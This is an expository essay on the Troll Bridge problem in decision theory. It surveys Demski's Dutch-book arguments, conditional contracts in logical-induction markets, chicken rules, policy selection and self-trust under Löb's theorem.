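In general, the ticket is worth the probability of the act times the difference between the two expectations. If the counterfactual expectation is lower, the bookmaker reverses the payments. The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than the agent does or predict what the agent will do. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, his first version of the argument, Demski points out that the agent's possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable. A bookmaker can therefore take very little from an agent whose two expectations differ only for acts it will almost certainly not perform.

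The argument assumes that the bets don't affect what the agent does at the bridge. One critic doubted this, since the ticket's value depends on the agent's own act. Demski answered that the payments could be very small, but admitted that this reply was not completely convincing. The argument also assumes that the agent's counterfactual beliefs about the bets themselves are reasonable. For example, an agent that believed lightning would strike if it bought a ticket would refuse to buy one.

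Spohn and Levi's thesis does not block the first bet. That bet requires the agent to have a credence in crossing, but the agent makes the bet before it starts to choose, when crossing is still a future act, and the thesis permits credences about future acts. The second offer requires no credence in crossing.

Demski argues that considering a particular act gives the agent no good reason to change its mind about the ticket, because it receives no new information between the two offers. Even if it did, an agent that can foresee selling at a loss whatever it learns should not buy the ticket in the first place.

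Random exploration causes more trouble for the argument. Suppose an agent intends to wade and will cross only if a random device overrides its choice, which has a positive probability of happening. The ticket then works like insurance against being overridden. The agent sells it as part of its choice to wade, but if the device takes over, that choice never takes effect and the agent may still hold the ticket when it pays, so its loss is no longer certain. Demski conceded that such an agent escapes the Dutch book but maintained that CDT still advises it to accept one.

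The most important reply is that a CDT agent may know what it will do. If CDT recommends crossing and the agent is sure it will comply, its credence in crossing is 1. Its conditional expectation for crossing is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8, the same as its counterfactual expectation, so the ticket has no value and the bookmaker makes no profit. Demski accepts that his argument doesn't apply to acts with probability 0. He thinks real agents are rarely so sure of their acts, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents that may not follow it.

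Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, argue against CDT without using bets of this kind. In their first scenario, a buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1 each. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's credence that the likelier box contains money is at least 0.5. Under CDT, that box is therefore worth at least $1.50 to him, and he should buy it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3, so on average he loses 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this scenario to a Dutch book over time.

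Agents that follow EDT can lose money too. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which an agent that follows EDT predictably does worse than one that follows CDT. He argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases that make each look better than the other. This weakens a simple comparison of winnings more than it weakens Demski's objection to an agent valuing the same ticket in two ways.

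### Agreement in practice

Demski concludes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, but not that agents should follow EDT. He proposes that the two expectations agree in situations that actually occur but may differ in hypothetical ones.

Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and its conditional expectations are the same. No bookmaker can exploit it. If PA proved D, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10, so it would still cross. This prevents the Löbian argument from producing a proof of D. Without that proof, nothing forces the agent's real conditional expectation down to −10, and the two expectations remain equal.

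If the agent instead computed its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, both would fall in the imagined case and the agent would refuse to cross. The solution therefore requires the agent to get two numbers that ought to be equal from separate sources. The troll could be changed to punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski thinks this would spoil the problem, because the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and followers of EDT don't cross, so nobody could use the bridge.

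He calls the theory he wants restrictive counterfactual decision theory. It would need more axioms than permissive CDT to make the two expectations converge with experience. But it could not include the rule that if PA proves "if B, then A", then A would happen if B did. That rule would make the proof of D a reason to refuse again.

### Bets that return the stake

The difficulty is finding a learning process that makes the two expectations match. Demski tests his ideas on a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the small box contains $1 and the large box contains $10 or nothing. The agent's beliefs come from a market like the one in logical induction, with two competing views about what would happen.

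On the physical view, the content of the large box doesn't depend on the choice, so if the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, taking one is worth $5 and taking both is worth $6. On the logical view, the prediction would have matched whatever the agent did, so taking one is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10. The logical view was right about taking one box, but the physical view now implies that the large box was full all along, so taking both would have yielded $11. If most of the market's money backs the physical view, the price for taking both boxes moves towards 11. Traders who bet that taking both would yield $1 lose their money, and no observation can prove them right, because the agent didn't take both boxes. Demski suspected, but hadn't proved, that the physical view could survive this way forever. A commenter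 doubted it, arguing that the price for the act not taken might stay where it was.

Ordinary conditional bets avoid this difficulty. A bet on what happens if the agent takes both boxes returns the stake if it takes only one. The traders who hold the logical view therefore lose nothing on the act the agent didn't take, and they profit from predicting $10 when the others predicted $5.

But ordinary conditional bets bring back the Troll Bridge problem. A trader builds such a bet from two separate parts: a bet that the agent will cross and get +10, and a hedge that pays if the agent doesn't cross. If PA proves D, the first part becomes worthless, because PA has ruled out a safe crossing. The conditional probability of a safe crossing then falls to 0 before the agent has tried to cross.

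Demski therefore suggests a conditional contract whose parts cannot be traded separately. The buyer makes money if the agent crosses safely, loses the stake if the agent crosses and is blown up, and gets the stake back if the agent wades. A trader who relies on a proof of D can profit only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If the bridge holds every time, that trader keeps losing, so the price of a safe crossing can stay high despite the proof.

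The agent would probably still need a chicken rule, because it can't learn about an act it never performs from contracts that always return the stake. This need not bring back the Löbian argument. The agent might cross because the contract prices favour crossing, so it is no longer provable in PA that a crossing must be due to the chicken rule.

This solution requires a radical change to the idea of conditional probability. Many philosophers deny that the ratio P(A and B) / P(B) defines conditional probability, since the ratio is undefined when P(B) is 0, but they usually accept the ratio when P(B) is positive. Demski's contracts could depart from it even then, because a proof of "if B, then A" need not determine their prices. He admitted in the comments that the idea sounds like a huge hack.

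### What the agent could learn by crossing

Demski expects a patient agent to try the bridge if its two expectations for crossing remain far apart, because finding out which is right could improve many later choices. If crossing keeps succeeding, both expectations should approach +10. His argument assumes that the agent doesn't suspect a trap, a mistake it could never recover from. An agent that feared one might reasonably never experiment, and its two expectations might then never converge.

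The commenter found this unsatisfying as an answer to a puzzle about reasoning. One agent could start out believing that crossing would yield +10 and confirm it by crossing, while another could start out believing that crossing would yield −10 and never test it. The commenter thought starting with the convenient belief merely avoided the question of how to reason about the bridge.

He also described a more adaptable troll that could blow up the bridge if whatever system the agent uses to reason about counterfactuals is inconsistent. If that system can describe the agent and prove enough about itself, the Löbian argument can apply again within it. Demski replied that his system would be too weak for this, since he wants it to have very few rules about counterfactuals. But he accepted that an agent could learn something like PA from experience, and that even his proposed market might fail if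 the traders started with the wrong distribution of money.

The two also disagreed about whether the original argument contains a mistake. The commenter said that nobody had identified a bad inference in it. Demski suspected that the mistake was in the step from "it is not the case that the agent crosses and gets +10" to "the agent would not get +10 if it crossed". The first statement is true of any agent that wades, whatever would have happened if it had crossed.

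Demski had no finished theory that blocks this step while letting the agent learn, and wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". The modified market in *Passing Troll Bridge*, from three years earlier, is a more definite design, but it follows logic less strictly. Demski found this interesting but worryingly unprincipled, because making such an agent's beliefs more accurate could make its decisions worse.

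## Whether to limit the agent's logic or accept its verdict

The proof that the probabilistic agent refuses to cross depends on the agent giving credence 1 to whatever PA proves. One could relax this requirement instead of looking for a theory of counterfactuals. A commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs*, an introduction to the problem for non-specialists, asked whether it would help to treat an act as only 99.9 per cent likely when there is a proof that the agent will do it, since agents are fallible.

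Suppose the agent gives every statement PA proves a credence of 0.999. If PA proves D, the statement that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent can still have a credence of 0.001 that it will cross safely. Its conditional credence in safety then has an upper limit:

P(safe | cross) ≤ 0.001 / P(cross)

If the agent's credence in crossing is 0.5, the limit is 0.002. With a possible gain of 10, it could then cross if it stood to lose 0.01, but not if it stood to lose 10. If its credence in crossing is 0.001, the limit is 1, so the proof of D doesn't constrain the conditional credence at all. A proof of D alone is therefore no longer enough to show that the agent will refuse, and Löb's theorem can't be applied without that step. But it is strange that the doubt makes crossing most feasible when the agent is almost sure it won't cross.

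*Pitfalls with Proofs* replies that such a change can block the argument but looks ad hoc. It quotes Demski's objection, from *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that an agent gives away free money if it doubts proved statements. For example, if it charges 0.999 for a ticket that pays 1 if a proved statement is true, it loses 0.001 on every ticket. Demski admits that the loss is small, but he sees no principle of good belief that favours accepting it. Raising the credence to 1 would improve the agent's beliefs and could stop it crossing the bridge. The modified market in *Passing Troll Bridge* has the same weakness, because traders can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on statements that are already settled.

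The commenter answered that an agent can't be certain it will act as designed, because something random might go wrong. This is a good reason for the agent to doubt that it will stay off the bridge, but it may not be a reason to doubt that crossing is disastrous. If a random fault sends the agent across, the troll may treat this like random exploration and blow up the bridge.

### Values for impossible worlds

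*Counterfactual Induction* departs from ordinary probability more systematically. People who wonder how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect pencil prices imagine the shortage and ask what would follow. They don't calculate two probabilities and divide one by the other. The post therefore looks for a way to value a statement X directly in an imagined world where A is true, even if A is impossible. Its first attempt amounts to a ratio of proof lengths:

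value of X given A = (shortest contradiction from A and X) / (shortest contradiction from A)

If it takes 1000 steps to derive a contradiction from A, but only 10 once X is added, X has a value of 10/1000, or 0.01. If X doesn't help to refute A, it has a value of 1. However, X and its negation may both be irrelevant to the refutation, which gives both a value of 1. The post therefore uses a version of this ratio only as an upper limit. It also requires the values of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and the value of "X or Y" to be no more than the values of X and Y combined.

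Values that meet these requirements need not be probabilities. For example, suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every statement that narrows the outcome to one, two or three of them has a value of 1/2. If a market used probabilities as its prices, one share in each event would cost 1 in total, but the four shares would be worth 2, so traders could drain the market of money. The post therefore lets the prices break the rules of probability too. Its author could not show that the requirement about "X or Y" is always compatible with the others.

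This method doesn't seem to help at the bridge. If PA is consistent, the chicken rule prevents PA from refuting the statement that the agent crosses. But once PA has proved D, adding the claim that the crossing is safe produces a contradiction. A safe crossing therefore has a value of 0, the same as its conditional probability. This is perhaps unsurprising, since Eisenstat devised the problem as a counterexample to theories based on proof length.

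### Banning the supposition

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* wanted to restrict the agent's logic. He argued that if PA is consistent, it is contradictory to suppose both that the agent crosses and that PA proves crossing disastrous, so nothing that follows from supposing both is reliable. He claimed that the same method would prove "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2".

Demski replied that ordinary logic allows any supposition, even one that contradicts an earlier one. For example, to prove that A implies not-not-A, one supposes A, then supposes not-A and derives a contradiction. A ban would rule out this harmless proof too. He also found the gap in the commenter's parody. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2", and suppose the agent crosses. It follows at most that PA *proves* 1 = 2, but Löb's theorem requires showing that 1 actually equals 2. In the original bridge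 problem, the troll supplies the missing step because he causes an actual explosion if a contradiction is provable.

### Agents that have no logic to respect

Vanessa Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which each of an agent's hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. According to Demski, the theory guarantees that if the world fits one of the agent's partial hypotheses, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can.

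Demski wrote that an agent must respect logic to solve Troll Bridge meaningfully, and that infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic. Kosoy asked for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski said he had none and didn't claim that such an agent was defective. He found it hard to construct an interesting version of the problem for it, since a troll that merely punishes exploration doesn't expose any bad reasoning.

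He thought it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cross, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge. But this might not explain how to reason correctly about the bridge. A capable learner probably does some logical reasoning internally, even if its learning rule doesn't explicitly include logic, and one could ask how that reasoning avoids Löb's theorem. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but said she didn't know what would result.

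Later in the exchange, she questioned the use of betting arguments to judge beliefs, asking why it matters that traders could exploit an agent if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, standards for belief should come from what helps the agent achieve its goals. This also counts against Demski's complaint about free money, since an agent that loses 0.001 on each of a few bets and gains 10 at the bridge comes out ahead. Demski accepted that her objection showed a weakness of betting arguments, but defended them because they lead to so many principles that seem right for other reasons.

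### Doing without the chicken rule

Every version of the argument in *Troll Bridge* uses some form of the chicken rule, but removing the rule can make the agent refuse to cross even a perfectly safe bridge. Suppose the probabilistic agent instead stays whenever its credence in crossing is 0. A proof that it won't cross would then keep it off the bridge, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent would turn down the payoff of 10 for crossing, like an agent without the rule in the five-and-ten problem.

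*Pitfalls with Proofs* describes a similar weakness in a robot that obeys any proof about what it will do, and argues that, by Löb's theorem, such a robot could be made to do anything. This is slightly too strong, since the robot cannot obey proofs that it will do two incompatible things. But its choice does depend on which proof it looks for first, not on what it would gain.

Demski calls this a catch-22 because the chicken rule prevents spurious proofs but makes the Troll Bridge argument possible. He thinks dropping the rule would be worse, because spurious proofs are much more common. They can arise in any choice, whereas the bridge problem needs a troll who knows how the agent thinks. Anyone who drops the rule therefore needs another way to block spurious proofs, which Demski suggests may require a full theory of logical counterfactuals.

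### Stopping before the proof

A commenter called Chantiel proposed a simpler way to cross. Chantiel would reason, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross", and then stop thinking about it. An agent could do the same if it had a special action for dropping a line of thought and regularly considered whether to take it. If it foresaw that a line of thought would harm it, it could stop in time.

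Demski asked what reasoning would lead the agent to stop. If it stops because it has seen the proof that crossing is disastrous, it is too late. The proof is short, so the agent may find it before it even considers stopping. But an agent that stops very early has to rely on beliefs it has hardly had time to work out. If it finds the proof after 1000 steps of reasoning, but its beliefs about bridges and trolls become reliable only after a million, there is no good time to stop. And if it wrongly decides that a useful line of thought is dangerous, it has no way to discover the mistake.

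Demski added that this is no longer ordinary EDT, which has to finish calculating its expectations before it can choose. The proposal needs a theory of how long to think, which he considers a separate hard problem. Chantiel replied that other puzzles require such a theory anyway, because some predictors penalize agents for thinking in too much detail, and that solving those puzzles would also solve Troll Bridge without further work.

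Chantiel also pointed out that the original proof might not apply to an agent that avoids certain thoughts. In that proof, an agent that crosses despite a proof of D must have followed the chicken rule. This agent might instead have crossed because it deliberately never looked for a proof of D, and it regards not looking as sensible. Demski agreed that there were many things to try here and maintained only that the proposal replaces one unsolved problem with another.

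### Rolling back

Chantiel's other idea was to let the agent find the proof, then return to its earlier beliefs, mark that line of reasoning as forbidden and explore a different one. If the agent did this whenever it learned something unwelcome, it would ignore all bad news, so Chantiel suggested that it use its ordinary decision procedure to choose a rule for when to go back. That procedure would rate a rule of forgetting everything unpleasant poorly, but it might favor a rule of forgetting Troll Bridge proofs.

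Demski doubted that the agent could return to its earlier state. If nothing about that state changed, the agent would find the same proof again. If the state now included a warning, the agent might infer what it had forgotten from the prohibition. To avoid such clues, the agent would have to decide whether to go back using only what it knew before, which is the proposal to stop early. Demski called the restored state "contaminated" and the whole approach "phony updatelessness".

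Genuine forgetting can also be harmful. In Demski's example, a powerful predictor rewards one act and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers the scheme. An agent that discovers it and then forgets no longer knows which act earns the reward, but can still be punished for choosing another. So rollback is a poor general policy. It may not fail at the bridge, though, because the troll reacts to the agent's reason for crossing, not to whether it once knew a proof. If the agent forgets the proof and crosses because the odds look good, the original troll doesn't blow up the bridge.

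### Choosing a policy in advance

Policy selection is a more disciplined way to limit the influence of later thoughts. The agent uses its early beliefs to choose a rule for responding to whatever it later observes or proves, and then follows that rule, so it doesn't need to avoid or forget anything.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the idea with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or $45. After the coin lands heads, paying just loses the agent $10. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the flip.

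The agent could adopt a policy of crossing the bridge no matter what it later proves about crossing. Even a proof of D would then not stop it, so PA could not derive D from the assumption that D is provable. The difficulty is deciding when the agent should choose this policy. In Demski's 2017 sketch, the stage at which the agent chooses keeps advancing, so the agent eventually has the proof when it chooses, and it refuses to cross. If that stage never advances, the agent may keep crossing, but it must also follow its earliest judgement about everything else.

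An agent that is still working out its mathematics starts with beliefs that Demski and his co-authors call "terrible". In logical induction, those beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent bound by them might, for no reason, adopt a policy of never crossing bridges.

Ideally, the agent would use what it learns later unless it had a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if its estimate is less than 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

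They don't yet have a comparable rule for mathematical discoveries, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. A good rule would have the agent ignore a proof of D but act on a proof that the bridge is too weak to hold it.

### Accepting the refusal

One could also keep every premise and accept that the agent won't cross. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski mentions the possibility that the problem is too hard and that agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. He told a commenter that he was much more inclined to say this than to call the agent's reasoning perfectly reasonable.

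Some commenters thought the agent's verdict was reasonable. One argued that imagining an undecided statement to be true means adding it as an axiom, as mathematicians add the axiom of choice to set theory. If we add "the agent crosses" to PA, the larger theory proves that the bridge blows up. Another compared crossing to a spell that only someone with a cracked soul can cast. Casting the spell shows that the caster's soul is cracked but doesn't cause the crack.

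The same defence applies to the agent's belief in D. An agent with this program crosses only under the chicken rule, so it is right to treat its own crossing as a sign of disaster.

Suppose, however, that a designer can send either the standard agent or one that crosses on good odds whatever PA proves. If PA is consistent, the standard agent gets 0 and the other gets 10. A defender of the standard agent can reply that this compares two programs, whereas the agent chooses only between two acts, and its program can't get the 10. That may justify the agent's choice, but it doesn't justify the program. The program makes crossing a bad sign because it would refuse to cross if it had a proof of D. Similarly, the chess player who never sacrifices on careful days is right about what her sacrifices indicate, but she wins less often than she could.

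### Whether the troll is unfair

Defenders of the agent can also argue that the troll is unfair. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for the programming language its designers used or the details of how it thinks. The troll fails this standard because his response to an agent that crosses the bridge depends on its reasons for crossing.

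But if PA is consistent, the troll never punishes the standard agent, because the agent infers that it would be punished for crossing and stays off the bridge. The threat does change the agent's choice, since the same agent would cross an ordinary bridge. Still, a complaint about unfair punishment would fit better if the agent had actually been punished.

Whether the problem is a fair test also depends on what counts as a bad reason. Chantiel proposed that any agent crosses for a bad reason if it crosses even though crossing provably turns out badly. Chantiel argued that no agent could safely cross such a troll's bridge unless it expected staying to be worth less than −10. Demski objected that this definition assumes that a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" is a good reason not to cross, which is the point in dispute, so the troll would punish everyone who disagreed.

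That is why Demski leaves it to each theory's supporters to judge whether the punished reason is bad. Few people would defend crossing merely because one is certain one won't cross. The case against the punished reason is weaker for the proof-seeking agent. Demski says his verdict on that agent depends almost entirely on whether it can reasonably regard the consistency of PA as under its control.

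### Trust in future selves

One might expect an agent that distrusts its own crossing to distrust its future choices too. Demski and colleagues study when an agent that could modify itself would leave its future choices alone. Earlier work on this question considered agents that had to prove their later acts acceptable. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle there, because such an agent can't generally prove that whatever it later proves will be true. Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Löb's theorem still affects the probabilistic agent at the bridge, but only because that agent gives credence 1 to everything PA proves.

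Demski and his co-authors begin with an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its choices has no later decisions to trust.

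An agent that makes its choices one at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it should press red now, even though pressing green both times would be better. One can assume that such failures don't happen, but then the agent trusts itself only because it has been assumed to choose well.

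Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It concludes that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act, given five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying act changes exactly one other choice and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a choice by self-modification is worth as much as making that choice without it.
- If the agent supposes that its other choice will be the best one, it expects at least as much utility as it would if it knew what that choice was.
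- The agent is certain that its separate choices won't conflict in the way the button presses do.
- The agent knows that it maximizes expected utility, but not which acts this will lead to.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. The third assumption requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its choice will be before it knows what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A chess player who expects to blunder on careless days doesn't meet this condition, so she can't use the theorem to justify trusting her later moves.

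The theorem doesn't cover the bridge either, because the second assumption fails there. Suppose the agent can replace its program with one that simply crosses, and the troll still strikes only when the chicken rule causes a crossing. The agent expects −10 if it crosses with its present program and +10 if it replaces the program first, although both crossings would look the same to an onlooker. It would therefore choose to rewrite itself, and would give up almost 10 units of utility for the chance to do so.
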